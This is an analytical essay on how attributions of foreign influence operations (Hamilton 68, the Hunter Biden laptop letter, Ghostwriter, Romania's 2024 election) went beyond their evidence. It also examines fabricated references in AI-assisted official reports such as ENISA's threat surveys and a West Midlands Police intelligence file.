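In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched a website that followed 600 Twitter accounts and displayed the hashtags, topics and links they were tweeting. A Reuters story in Fortune, *This New Website Aims to Track Russian-Backed Propaganda on Twitter* (2017), said analysts had identified the accounts as spreading Russian propaganda. The Alliance kept the list secret, saying that users would change their behaviour if it named them and that it did not want to accuse even one person wrongly.

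The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explains how the team chose the accounts. The team started from three groups: users who promoted disinformation in step with the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik, openly pro-Russian users and their followers, and apparently automated accounts that boosted the others. Each group led to a network of thousands of accounts. The team scored every account on how much it interacted with the rest of the network and how closely it resembled the starting accounts, then kept the highest scorers.

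A score like this measures an account's associations, so an American who sincerely agrees with RT about Syria and spends all day retweeting like-minded people could score as high as a troll farm employee. The team wrote that the list included users who might not realise they were part of a pro-Russian network, and that Russia did not directly control all the accounts. It also put the list's accuracy at 98% or better, which left up to 12 accounts that might not belong, but that figure covered whether accounts were relevant to the network, not how many were Russian.

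The press soon dropped the distinction. In January 2018 a news report described the accounts as "believed to be operated by Kremlin-linked groups". The report was reposted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2018), which employed Clint Watts, a founder of the dashboard. It also said the accounts' use of #ReleaseTheMemo, a hashtag demanding the release of a Republican memo about FBI surveillance, had risen by 286,700% in two days. A percentage rise depends on its starting point. If the accounts had used the hashtag once before, they would have needed only 2,868 uses to produce that rise, or fewer than five each.

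Many outlets ran such stories, which made the evidence look broader than it was. Common Dreams (2018) quotes BuzzFeed's finding that nearly every story blaming "Russian bots" could be traced to this one dashboard. Watts himself told BuzzFeed he was "not convinced on this bot thing" and thought the narrative was overdone. FPRI's *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Quoted in the Nation* (2018) also includes this remark.

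Twitter had better information than any of the reporters because its staff worked out in late 2017 which accounts were on the list, using the data that the dashboard requested from the company. The journalist Matt Taibbi published their internal emails in January 2023. According to his article in Racket News, Twitter found that 36 of the 644 accounts, or about 6%, had been registered in Russia. Staff wrote that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots" and that many belonged to legitimate users in the United States, Canada and Britain. Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, wanted to tell the Alliance that Twitter would release the list if the Alliance didn't. Colleagues advised caution, and the company only warned reporters and some senators privately.

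Taibbi's evidence that the dashboard was a scam is weaker than his evidence that the list was full of ordinary people. In Twitter Files' *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (2023), he acknowledges that a third party searched the company's emails for him, so relevant material may be missing. Country of registration is also a poor test, since Russian operators who pose as Americans try to hide where they are. The published methodology described the mixture of accounts from the start, so the mixture is hard to call a concealed fraud.

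In its reply to Taibbi, the Alliance for Securing Democracy blames journalists and politicians for ignoring its caveats. It had published follow-up guidance stating that some of the accounts were "real users" and that many were not in Russia, and it had disputed stories that said a conservative hashtag campaign originated in Russia. It also notes that Twitter's later data contained over 5,000 mentions of #ReleaseTheMemo by accounts that Twitter tied to foreign operations. This is evidence that foreign accounts used the hashtag, but it does not support the news stories, because the Alliance itself thought at the time that Russian-linked actors were probably a very small part of the traffic.

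The original document's methodology mentions a manual review of the final list to remove noise, but in its reply the team concedes that it did not individually review or verify all the accounts. The manual review may have been only a skim, but outsiders could not check because they did not have the list.

The team measured which accounts amplified Russian themes, but this did not show that Russia controlled those accounts, as readers assumed. It is now almost certain that the list included many genuine Western users and that stories about "Russian bots" based on the dashboard alone lacked adequate support. Whether the team should have foreseen the misreading is more a matter of judgement, though calling the product a tracker of "Russian influence operations" did invite it. In December 2018 the Alliance replaced the dashboard with one that follows only openly state-run or state-backed accounts.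 Jonathon Morgan, who had helped develop the scoring, was meanwhile caught up in the scandal over the 2017 Alabama false flag, in which Americans imitated a Russian operation.

### The letter about Hunter Biden's laptop

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son, had apparently abandoned at a Delaware repair shop. Five days later, 51 former intelligence officials released a letter saying the emails' arrival had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". America First Legal (2023), a conservative group, quotes the letter and attached it to a complaint to the Federal Election Commission.

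The signatories acknowledged that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and that "we do not have evidence of Russian involvement", only experience that made them deeply suspicious. One signatory explains that suspicion in The Bulwark's *Trump Is Still Obsessed With the Hunter Biden Laptop Letter*. US intelligence agencies had warned twice that year that Russia was interfering in the election. Rudy Giuliani, who gave the material to the *Post*, had looked for damaging information in Ukraine and received material there from a politician whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence. The signatory also found the story of how Giuliani got the laptop's contents very strange.

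These are decent reasons to investigate Russia but much weaker evidence that Russia did it. A damaging leak shortly before an election, passed through a candidate's lawyer and with a murky chain of custody, is what one would expect from a Russian operation, but also from an American political operative who had got hold of a real laptop. In terms of the odds calculation for State A, "classic earmarks" describes only the top half of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if Russia was responsible. If the probability of seeing it otherwise is about as large, the earmarks should barely move the estimate from the officials' initial suspicion.

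News outlets then made the claim stronger. The Hill's *50 former intelligence officials warn NY Post story sounds like Russian disinformation* used "sounds like" and quoted the caveat, but Politico, which had the story first, ran the headline "Hunter Biden story is Russian disinfo, dozens of former intel officials say". Three days later Joe Biden told a debate audience that the former officials had called the accusation against him "a Russian plan" and that former heads of the CIA had dismissed it as "a bunch of garbage", though none of them had written that.

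Changing "information operation" to "disinformation" altered the meaning, because disinformation is false, whereas an information operation can use authentic material, as Russian hackers did when they released Democratic Party emails in 2016. The headline therefore merged two questions, whether the emails in the story were real and whether Russia had a hand in their release. A reader who later learned that the emails were real would conclude that the officials had been wrong about both.

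The signatory writing in The Bulwark blames this on the headline, on Biden and on Trump's supporters. He is partly right, but the letter was less careful than he remembers. Further down, the officials referred to "our view that the Russians are involved" and demanded that Russia stop interfering in American democracy. A reader, or a model asked for a one-sentence summary, could take either this passage or the more careful one above it as the letter's message, and the less careful passage is easier to quote.

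Much of the later evidence concerns the laptop's authenticity. Two experts who examined a copy of the data for the *Washington Post* used the cryptographic signatures that Google and other companies attach to messages to verify thousands of emails (Timberg, Viser and Hamburger, 2022). The check was limited because some of the data had been damaged and other people had handled the contents, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Into Hunter Biden’s Laptop Found Problems With Determining Authenticity*. At Hunter Biden's trial on firearms charges in June 2024, FBI agent Erika Jensen testified that the laptop's serial number matched Apple's records (The Washington Times, 2024). She also testified that she had not analysed whether anyone had added, removed or altered files, according to emptywheel's *How to Think about the Hunter Biden “Laptop”*.

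There is still no evidence that Russia played a role. The signatory concedes that he knows of no firm evidence that the laptop was part of a Russian deception. On the day of the letter, John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, said that the laptop was not part of a Russian disinformation campaign because no intelligence supported that idea. He had the widest access to secret material of any official, so he was in a good position to know what the agencies had. But he was also an appointee of the president whose campaign was using the laptop, and a lack of intelligence five days into a story does not prove that there was nothing to find. The continued lack of evidence six years later is a much stronger reason to doubt Russian involvement.

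Republican-led staff of the House Judiciary and Intelligence Committees report in *The Intelligence Community 51* (2024) that Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, began drafting the letter after a call from Antony Blinken, then an adviser to Biden's campaign. Morell testified that he wanted to warn the public about Russia and to help Biden win. He and at least one other signatory were on contract to the CIA at the time. The agency cleared the text in about six hours, but its review board was checking for classified information and did not assess whether the argument was sound. Morell had not told the other signatories about his contact with the campaign, and even a writer who defended him in The Bulwark thinks he should have.

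The committees conclude that the letter was a political operation from the start. Morell's testimony largely supports that in his own case. It does not show that he or the other 50 signatories disbelieved what they signed, and his first aim suggests that he did believe it.

On 23 October 2026 the Justice Department charged two former FBI intelligence officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, with lying to Congress in 2023 about what they knew about Hunter Biden's laptop and about their task force's role in related investigations. Floris's lawyers call the charges false and politically timed, according to ABC News' *2 ex-FBI officials charged with making false statements about Hunter Biden's laptop* (2026). Because the charges concern the officials' testimony, the outcome will not settle who was behind the leak.

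The laptop was almost certainly Hunter Biden's, and a large share of the emails are genuine, though nobody has authenticated every file. A Russian role in the leak is unproven and, after so much searching, looks unlikely. The officials' mistake was to present what they already suspected as though it were a finding. ICD 203's rule on separating evidence from judgement would have only partly caught this mistake, because they did separate the two in one sentence, which few people repeated.

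### Ghostwriter

The long-running Ghostwriter campaign in eastern Europe combined hacking with fabricated stories, many of them about NATO. Four public statements show how its attribution changed.

| Date | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant | The campaign is aligned with Russian security interests |
| 6 September 2021 | German Federal Foreign Office | Russian military intelligence, the GRU, is behind the activity in Germany |
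| 24 September 2021 | European Union | "Some" member states have associated the activity with the Russian state |
| 16 November 2021 | Mandiant | The hacking group involved has links to the Belarusian government |

The public evidence in September 2021 was mostly contextual. Hackers had targeted politicians, officials and journalists in the EU, Germany was about to hold an election, and the stories suited Moscow. Dark Reading's *Belarus Linked to Big European Disinformation Campaign* reports that 22 of the 24 operations before mid-2020 were about nuclear weapons in eastern Europe, NATO troops spreading COVID-19, or NATO war crimes. Germany may well have had secret evidence too, but it published none that would let outsiders test the claim about the GRU.

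The EU's wording on GhostWriter was cautious. The text that Dissent (2021) reposted in *Declaration by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union* states only that some members had "associated these with the Russian state". According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *The limits of like-mindedness in cyberspace*, the declaration was a few small changes short of a collective attribution. But the EU also used it to urge Russia to respect international norms, which makes little sense unless Russia was responsible. The Record drew that conclusion in its headline, *EU formally blames Russia for GhostWriter hack and influence operation*, which omitted the qualifier "some member states".

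FireEye's original finding was also strengthened in later coverage. The Record quotes the company as calling the campaigns "aligned with Russian security interests", which describes whose interests the content suited, not who produced it. MalwareTips' *Mandiant attributes Ghostwriter APT attacks to Belarus* reports the finding as an attribution to "Russian threat actors". A drafting model given only the later article could not recover the weaker claim.

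Mandiant's November report changed the case for attribution because it had technical evidence. *UNC1151 Assessed with High Confidence to have Links to Belarus* (Roncone, Wahlstrom et al., 2021) linked UNC1151, the hacking group that gave Ghostwriter technical support, to the Belarusian government. According to SecurityWeek, the operators appeared to be in Minsk, possibly with ties to the Belarusian military, and their activities did not overlap with those of known Russian groups. SecurityWeek also reports that before Belarus's 2020 election they targeted people in the country, some of whom the government later arrested. A Russian service might have wanted those people's passwords, but the Belarusian security services had a much more obvious use for them.

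Mandiant assessed the hacking group separately from the Ghostwriter propaganda campaign. It linked the group to Belarus with high confidence, but described Belarus as only "at least partially responsible" for Ghostwriter. It found no direct evidence of Russian contributions but could not rule them out.

Recorded Future's *Ghostwriter in the Shell* accepts the Belarusian link but still judges Russian involvement likely. The security company cites Russia's military presence in Belarus, its training and influence there, and the Russian military's habit of disguising its operations as someone else's. The first two points are evidence that Russia had the opportunity. The third is risky to rely on, because if an absence of Russian traces counts as a sign of Russian deception, no finding could ever count in Russia's favour.

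The attribution of Ghostwriter to Russia is therefore unproven, but it has not been shown to be wrong. Germany and the other member states may have had evidence that Mandiant lacked, and Russia and Belarus could have shared the operation. The public mistake was to infer that Russia was responsible because the stories suited it, when they also suited Belarus, its close ally. The link between UNC1151 and Belarus is now well supported, but Russia's role in the campaign is still unresolved.

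### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a surge of support on TikTok. On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified summaries from the country's intelligence and security agencies. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the vote.

The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, undeclared payments to people who promoted Georgescu, and tens of thousands of attempted cyberattacks on election systems. They compared the online campaign with earlier Russian methods and discussed Russia's hostility to Romania at length, but included no proof that the Russian state had run the campaign. The court based its ruling on voter manipulation and opaque campaign funding, and did not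 name Russia. People abroad, though, summarized the events as Romania cancelling an election because of Russian interference.

Later that month the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that, according to the tax authority, the National Liberal Party had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The party was then in government and had its own candidate. The declassified documents had likened the campaign to a Russian operation in Ukraine, so one of the most striking similarities to Russian practice came from a campaign that a Romanian party had paid for. The party denied that it had meant to help Georgescu, and the marketing agency it had hired claimed that someone had altered the campaign.

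TikTok's account also differs from the agencies'. The company removed several networks that had promoted Georgescu, but it told the European Commission that it had not found a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with his campaign, according to documents that the US House Judiciary Committee published in February 2026. The committee's Republican majority chose the documents to support its argument that European regulators censor speech. TikTok also had reason to play down the problem, since the Commission was investigating its handling of the election.

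In September 2025, however, Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, described a sustained Russian disinformation campaign against the country and announced charges against Georgescu, who denies wrongdoing. The charges centre on an alleged plan to stir up violence after the annulment, so even a conviction would not establish who paid for the TikTok surge.

There was plainly an inauthentic and partly undeclared campaign for Georgescu, and Russian efforts to influence Romanian opinion are well documented. It is much less clear that Russia organised the surge that carried him to first place. The agencies relied on similarities to Russian methods, which misled them in at least one instance because domestic marketers use the same methods. The documents published in December 2024 could support the view that Russia was probably involved, but not much more.

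### Comparisons nobody made, and labels nobody checked

In the cases of Hamilton 68, the laptop letter and the Romanian documents, someone found a pattern that fitted a foreign operation but did not check how often it appears when there is no such operation. Researchers at the University of Southern California showed how much that check can matter when they reanalysed a 2023 study led by Pennsylvania State University, as Lee (2025) describes in *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations*. The study had reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among the influence operations of thirteen states, including apparent collaboration between Russia and Iran and between Cuba and Venezuela.

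The original evidence was that accounts run by different states replied to, retweeted and mentioned one another. The Southern California group added a control set of ordinary users from the same regions who discussed similar topics at the same time, then applied several methods for detecting coordination to both sets. State-backed accounts and ordinary users did not differ significantly. People in Cuba and Venezuela who follow politics talk to each other anyway, and an account posing as one of them will do the same.

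In a hypothetical case, 40% of the state-backed accounts in two countries interact across the border, and so do 38% of ordinary users. The likelihood ratio is then 40 ÷ 38, or about 1.05, which would raise a 20% probability of coordination to 21%. Without a control group, an analyst might have guessed a ratio of 5 and arrived at 56%.

Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, overstates the result when he concludes that the analysis "demonstrates that no country or state is coordinating with other states". Finding no significant difference means only that the test did not detect coordination, and governments could agree on themes in a private meeting that leaves no trace in retweets. It is safer to conclude that the 2023 evidence does not support the claim of collaboration. The result also does not clear the individual accounts, because the researchers took the accounts' links to states as given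 and tested only whether the states were working together.

Automatic labels based on much simpler data can create the same false confidence. In November 2025 X, formerly Twitter, began to show the country in which each account was based. Within hours, users found popular accounts that presented themselves as American Trump supporters but appeared to be in Nigeria, Bangladesh or eastern Europe. Many users announced that they had uncovered foreign influence operations. Some of those accounts were probably impostors, but the labels depended partly on internet addresses, and X warned that travel or a VPN could make them wrong.

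Nikita Bier, X's head of product, acknowledged errors soon after the launch. The company withdrew a field showing where each account had been created, because the data were unreliable for older accounts. The label placed one journalist in Poland while he was reporting from Gaza. Critics accused him of faking his reports, and he answered with a video of himself among the ruins.

Even a correct label would support only the lowest grade of attribution, that an account's user is in a given country. It cannot distinguish a government employee from a man in Lagos who writes angry posts about American politics to earn advertising money. The labels are nonetheless easy to use in an AI draft because they are short, structured and official-looking. A model summarising 200 accounts could turn them into "72% of the network operates from Country B" without indicating that the figure came from a feature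 its maker had partly withdrawn.

### A fast attribution that held up

On 20 October 2020, one day after the laptop letter, Democratic voters in Florida, Alaska and other states received emails that threatened them unless they voted for Donald Trump. The sender claimed to be the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. The following evening, Ratcliffe blamed Iran at a press conference with the FBI director, Christopher Wray.

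Officials made the announcement hurriedly, two weeks before an election, and published almost none of their evidence. They named a foreign culprit that many viewers had not expected. The operators' carelessness had helped investigators, though the circumstances seemed likely to produce an error. Reuters reported that a video circulating with the emails, which purported to show someone hacking voter records, had briefly exposed file names and an internet address that helped investigators trace it.

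In November 2021 US prosecutors charged two Iranian men who had worked for a company in Iran, accusing them of obtaining data on over 100,000 voters from a state election website. The Treasury imposed sanctions on the company and several of its staff. Iran denied involvement, and neither man has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence. Even so, the attribution became more detailed over time and kept its main claim, unlike the attributions in the other cases here.

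The kind of evidence made the difference, not the speed. The emails' content pointed to the Proud Boys, and an analyst who asked who would write this way, or who would benefit, might have blamed Trump supporters or Russia. Officials followed technical traces, which pointed elsewhere. Their claims about motive were weaker, and motive was always harder to establish than who sent the emails. Ratcliffe told reporters that Iran wanted to damage Trump, which puzzled people who had just read emails demanding votes for him. US intelligence agencies later agreed that Iran had tried to undercut Trump's campaign, whereas prosecutors emphasised a compatible aim, undermining confidence in the election.

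### How often attributions fail

These cases can't show how often attributions are wrong. They are famous because people disputed them, and a list of famous disputes will contain many more failures than a random sample of attributions would. Adding older examples, such as the Zinoviev letter of 1924 or the Qatar hack of 2017, would not make the list more representative. The Iranian emails show that not every attribution fails, but that case was chosen deliberately, as were the four problem cases, so together they are still not a representative sample.

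The known errors do not show how often attributions are wrong. The largest platforms announced over 350 takedowns between 2018 and 2022, so a handful of known errors would give a rate of around 1% only if every unchallenged claim were correct. Most attributions go unchallenged because outsiders lack the data to challenge them. Critics were publicly questioning Hamilton 68 by 2018, for example, but they could not check who was on its list. The list's contents became public only because Twitter could reconstruct it and, five years later, had a new owner willing to open its emails to journalists.

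Which errors come to light also depends on politics. The laptop letter led to requests for documents, transcribed interviews and two congressional reports because one American party badly wanted to discredit it and had gained the power to investigate. No one in Washington has a similar motive to discredit a mistaken claim that some obscure network belonged to Iran. Iran's government would deny the claim, but it would also deny a correct one. Errors about unpopular states, which analysts accuse most often, are therefore probably undercounted.

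The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab launched the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker shortly before the 2020 US election to collect public allegations of foreign interference and score them for credibility, objectivity, evidence and transparency. Because it rates many claims by the same criteria, it can show more systematically than anecdotes which accusers support their claims. A drafting tool that included such scores with each claim would be safer than one that treated all published attributions alike.

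But the scores measure how well someone argued a case in public, and a well-argued case can be wrong. The Alliance for Securing Democracy published a detailed methodology, with named metrics and caveats, for a product that misled much of its audience. Ratcliffe and Wray, by contrast, disclosed very little and seem to have been right. An average score across the tracker could show how much evidence the public usually gets, but not how many of the accusations are true.

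Many attributions are also never shown to be right or wrong. In 2015 someone hacked Saudi Arabia's foreign ministry, and WikiLeaks published a trove of its documents. *Attributing digital covert action* (2024), the most detailed investigation of the affair, could not attribute all of it to anyone. It made progress by breaking the affair into parts, and attributed at least one of them to Iranian intelligence. Any attribution in the case therefore has to be judged part by part. The paper also says that press coverage of an earlier report on Iranian hackers overstated what the report's evidence proved about who was responsible.

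A reliable estimate of how often human analysts have made wrong attributions would need a random sample of past attributions and independent evidence of the truth about each, such as leaked internal records, defectors' testimony or evidence tested at trial. Such evidence is rare and doesn't surface at random. Until the human error rate is known, comparing AI-drafted attributions with the human record can't show whether AI drafting makes attributions more or less accurate.

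## Errors found in official reports prepared with AI

In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found faulty references and invented facts in several official documents prepared with AI. Two cases are similar to attribution work. The EU's cybersecurity agency published faulty references in reports about hostile states, and an English police force used an invented football match as intelligence about foreign supporters.

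### The ENISA threat reports

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) publishes a yearly survey of cyber threats to the EU. The October edition, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,875 incidents, including espionage that it tied to Russia, China and North Korea. It also has a chapter on foreign information manipulation, which uses data from the EU's diplomatic service. A month later, *ENISA Sectorial Threat Landscape* (Bakatsis, 2025) covered 586 incidents against public administration and listed Russian and Chinese hacking groups among the main adversaries.

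Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, security researchers at Westfälische Hochschule in Germany, became suspicious of the reports because many passages seemed inconclusive to them and some links to sources did not work. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which retells an investigation by *Der Spiegel*, states that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect. That must be the October report, because the November one has only about 150 footnotes.

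One faulty link supposedly led to a Microsoft page about APT29, a Russian hacking group, and had "APT29" in its address. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, but other companies use the older name, and Bakatsis cites a genuine Amazon page with "apt29" in its address. The faulty link therefore applied a plausible pattern to the wrong company. A language model could easily make that mistake when reconstructing an address from memory, but a person copying the address from a browser could not.

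ENISA admitted "deficiencies", blamed human error and said staff had used AI only for "minor editorial revisions". osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, another retelling of the *Spiegel* story, adds that the agency thought the AI had altered the links by accident and that the core content was still valid. An accidental change to the links is plausible, since a model asked to polish a page may regenerate the whole page, including the links. But ENISA had not disclosed its use of AI in the reports, and outsiders cannot verify the explanation without the earlier drafts.

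Even minor editing could obscure how far a state was involved. In their glossary, Boutemeur and colleagues use "state-aligned" for groups whose aims allegedly match a state's interests, without formal state control, and "state-nexus" for groups with alleged direct ties to a state. The distinction is already weak, because elsewhere in the report they define "nexus" as being aligned or associated "to some extent" with a country.

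Group names are not always interchangeable. Bakatsis lists Nobelium as another name for APT29, but also notes that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, divides APT29 into three groups, one of which is Nobelium. Replacing one name with the other could therefore attribute an operation to hackers ANSSI had not mentioned. With the Microsoft link, both names referred to the same Russian group, so the mistake did not accuse a different country.

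The references mattered more than they would in most reports because Boutemeur and colleagues relied solely on attributions by national authorities and technical findings by private companies they trusted to tie groups to states. They said they had referenced all of these. Readers who cannot open a source have to trust ENISA that someone else made the accusation.

ENISA has corrected both reports but has not announced a change to any judgement about a state. The October report's log has entries for December 2025 and January 2026, both reading "References edited". On 9 January 2026, ENISA added a notice to the November report (ENISA, 2025) that version 1.2 corrects "some broken links and typos". The corrected October report describes Russia-linked groups as the most active of the state-aligned groups targeting EU countries, followed by groups linked to China and North Korea.

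The notices indicate that only references and typos changed, but they do not list the individual corrections or state whether anyone reread the claims that the faulty links were supposed to support. Only a line-by-line comparison of the versions could rule out an unannounced change to a judgement.

ENISA adopted a policy on AI in April 2026 and has published a public version of it (ENISA, 2026). Staff may not use AI to draft significant portions of public documents, but may use it to edit them and to help with initial drafting. They must acknowledge its use, keep a record of prompts where applicable, and have a person verify every public report, including its footnotes, before publication. The policy does not mention the earlier errors. It would still allow the kind of editing that ENISA blamed for them, so avoiding similar errors depends on the human check. It also permits AI proofreading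 of final drafts, which could alter the links again if done after that check.

### What a 5.3% error rate means

The researchers' count gives an error rate of 26 ÷ 492, or 5.3%. That may sound low, but an important judgement often rests on several references. If each reference independently has a 5.3% chance of being faulty, the chance that a judgement resting on ten of them includes at least one faulty reference is:

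> 1 − (1 − 0.053)^10 ≈ 0.42, or 42%

For a judgement with three references the chance is 15%, and for one with twenty it is 66%.

It is doubtful, though, that the faults are independent of one another. If staff ran only some chapters through an AI tool, the faults would be concentrated in those chapters. The subject may matter too. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, invented more citations on specialised topics than on well-known ones. Writers also reuse references. In the corrected October report, one sentence about APT29 cites the same Microsoft page in two footnotes, so one wrong address could have made both footnotes faulty.

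Clustering changes how many judgements have a faulty reference, though not the average number of faulty references per judgement. Suppose 490 of the footnotes support 49 judgements, with ten footnotes for each. The 26 faulty footnotes would affect three judgements (6%) if they were concentrated in as few as possible, and 26 (53%) if each supported a different judgement. The 42% figure is the expected share if the faults were scattered at random.

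A claim can be true even if its link is dead, because websites move pages and people mistype addresses. For example, Bakatsis cites Ukraine's computer emergency response team, Amazon, Microsoft and Trend Micro for his account of an APT29 phishing campaign in October 2024. If the Microsoft link failed, the other three would remain, and the claim would probably stand. When the dead link is the only reference, however, the reader cannot tell whether the page has moved or never existed. Until someone finds the source, the reference should not count as evidence that the accused state is responsible.

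A working link does not show that the source supports the claim. Bakatsis describes the same ANSSI document in two different ways. In the main text, it concerns phishing emails that Nobelium had sent from hijacked accounts of foreign institutions since at least 2021. In the appendix, it concerns six waves of attacks in 2023 and 2024 that tricked ministry staff into granting permissions to a malicious application. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a reader would have to read the document to find out.

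The report as first published also has errors that no link checker would catch. It gives the share of incidents due to state-linked groups as 2.5% in two places, which would be about 15 incidents, and as 1.2% in another, which would be about seven. In the appendix, three of the twelve notable incidents have the wrong year in their summary tables. People often make mistakes like these, and there is no public evidence that AI caused the ones in this report.

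Reading the sources could also reveal missing accusations. The appendix lists the intruder on a Belgian MP's laptop as "unknown", although she blamed China, according to the headline of the Reuters article it cites. Leaving China out is defensible because a victim's claim is weaker than an attribution by a national authority, but a reader interested in Chinese espionage would want to know about her accusation.

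### The football match that never happened

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa hosted the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. The city council had barred the visiting supporters on the advice of a safety advisory group, which had followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence included a reference, generated by the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot, to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that had never taken place.

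The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force had not used AI to prepare intelligence reports. On 14 January 2026 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that one of Guildford's officers had since contradicted him and blamed incorrect evidence on "an AI hallucination" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the same debate, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson referred to "multiple denials". Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee that month.

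Mahmood had received a preliminary review that day from Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary. Cooke found that confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs, had influenced the force's recommendation. The force had spoken to Dutch police about violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024, but had not contacted police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where the club had played more recently and with less trouble.

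According to Mahmood, the force's written summary of events in Amsterdam also exaggerated or misstated the number of police deployed and the fans' links to the Israel Defence Forces. Mahmood said it made exaggerated or false claims that the fans had targeted Muslim communities, torn down Palestinian flags on a large scale, and attacked police officers and taxi drivers. The force also understated the danger to the Israeli fans. Mahmood did not attribute any of these distortions to AI.

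The order of events helps to show how much the invented match mattered.

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Police brief the safety advisory group orally |
| 10 October | Police send the group a letter containing inaccurate statements |
| 16 October | After a second oral briefing, the group decides to bar the away fans |
| 24 October | Police submit a report containing inaccurate statements, and the group upholds the ban |

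Jacques (2026) reports in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* that Cooke concluded the group had based its decision on the two oral briefings, which were "not materially inaccurate" apart from one discrepancy. The inaccuracies Cooke described were in the letter and the later report. If Cooke is right, the ban would probably have gone ahead without Copilot's mistake. The invented match may have made the written case look stronger, especially when the group reconsidered the ban on 24 October, but by then the force had settled on its recommendation.

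The force's existing beliefs had more influence. Cooke thought commanders would have had the exaggerated account of Amsterdam in mind when they chose their preferred option, even though the oral briefings were mostly accurate. Those beliefs probably also made the AI error harder to notice. A quick search of fixture lists would have shown that the match was invented, but an officer who expects Maccabi fans to cause trouble has little reason to check one more match in a file that supports banning them.

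AI contributed directly to the damage afterwards, because Guildford's false denial turned a careless mistake in an intelligence file into a question of whether MPs could trust what a chief constable told them. Mahmood declared that she had lost confidence in him, which she understood to be the first such declaration by a home secretary about a chief constable in over 20 years. She based this on all the failures Cooke's review found, of which AI was only one.

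Some accounts of the affair give AI a larger role than the review did. Jacques's article opens by stating that false intelligence from AI "was used to justify" the ban, but later reports Cooke's finding about the oral briefings. It also states that the chief constable compiled the false intelligence with AI. That is hard to reconcile with Mahmood's account, in which the chief constable denied that the force had used AI and one of his officers contradicted him. A model summarising only this article could blame the wrong person for the AI error.

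Politicians on both sides made stronger claims. The shadow home secretary, Chris Philp, called the force's claims about Amsterdam "a pack of lies", while Ayoub Khan, a Birmingham MP, called the criticism of the police a "witch hunt". Cooke found poor record keeping and had "significant concern" about how the force validated intelligence, but he found no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or other malign intent had motivated the officers.

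The Home Affairs Committee published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) on 22 February. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, opened an investigation into officers, staff and Guildford, who had by then left the force. It wrote to the committee about the investigation on 26 August (*Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct relating to its investigation*, 2026).

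### Fabricated citations elsewhere

Similar faults have appeared in documents on many subjects, from both governments and well-resourced firms. The South African government withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated, George reports. In the United States, a government report on children's health cited studies that did not exist, and the *Washington Post* found traces of OpenAI's citation software in dozens of its footnotes. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on AI agents in which only five of 45 citations were accurate, according to GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* lists the report as an AI incident. Like the disputed attributions, these cases are not a random sample, and the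 counts mix invented sources with inaccurate references to real ones.

### Has AI already caused a false accusation against a state?

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of AI drafting that led to a false accusation against a state. The ENISA reports are closest in subject, but their known faults are in the references, and the agency has not withdrawn any judgement about a state. The police case involved an unfounded or exaggerated claim about links to a foreign army, but nobody has traced that claim to AI. George writes that there is no public case of AI-generated citations undermining a nuclear assessment, but a false accusation could also appear in other kinds of document. It therefore remains open whether AI drafting has already led to one.

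Intelligence agencies have had the opportunity to make this mistake. According to George, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a generative AI tool that the CIA built for work with open sources. The CIA's chief technology officer has warned that current models still hallucinate, but analysts may have caught any hallucinations before they reached a finished attribution.

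Secrecy would make such a case hard to detect. Dietrich and Springer could find ENISA's errors because the agency had published its footnotes, which linked to public websites. They also knew which name Microsoft uses for APT29. In a classified report, few people would have both the clearance to see the references and a reason to check them, and any public version would omit the sourcing. The accused state might know the claim was false, but its denial would convince few people.

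If investigators did not know that a model had written part of a draft, they would probably blame a careless analyst for an invented source. Few attributions of influence operations get as much scrutiny as the West Midlands case did. Even there, the public learned about Copilot only after the home secretary had commissioned a review and MPs had questioned the chief constable in person, and he at first gave them the wrong answer.

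The lack of a known case would not rule out a few false accusations, or even dozens if exposure is unlikely. Suppose AI drafting had led to five false accusations, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that none had come to light would be 0.9^5, or 59%. With 50 such accusations, it would be 0.5%. At that exposure rate, a thorough search that found nothing would be strong evidence against dozens of cases but weak evidence against a few. If the chance of exposure were only 1%, even 50 false accusations would have a 61% chance of all staying hidden.

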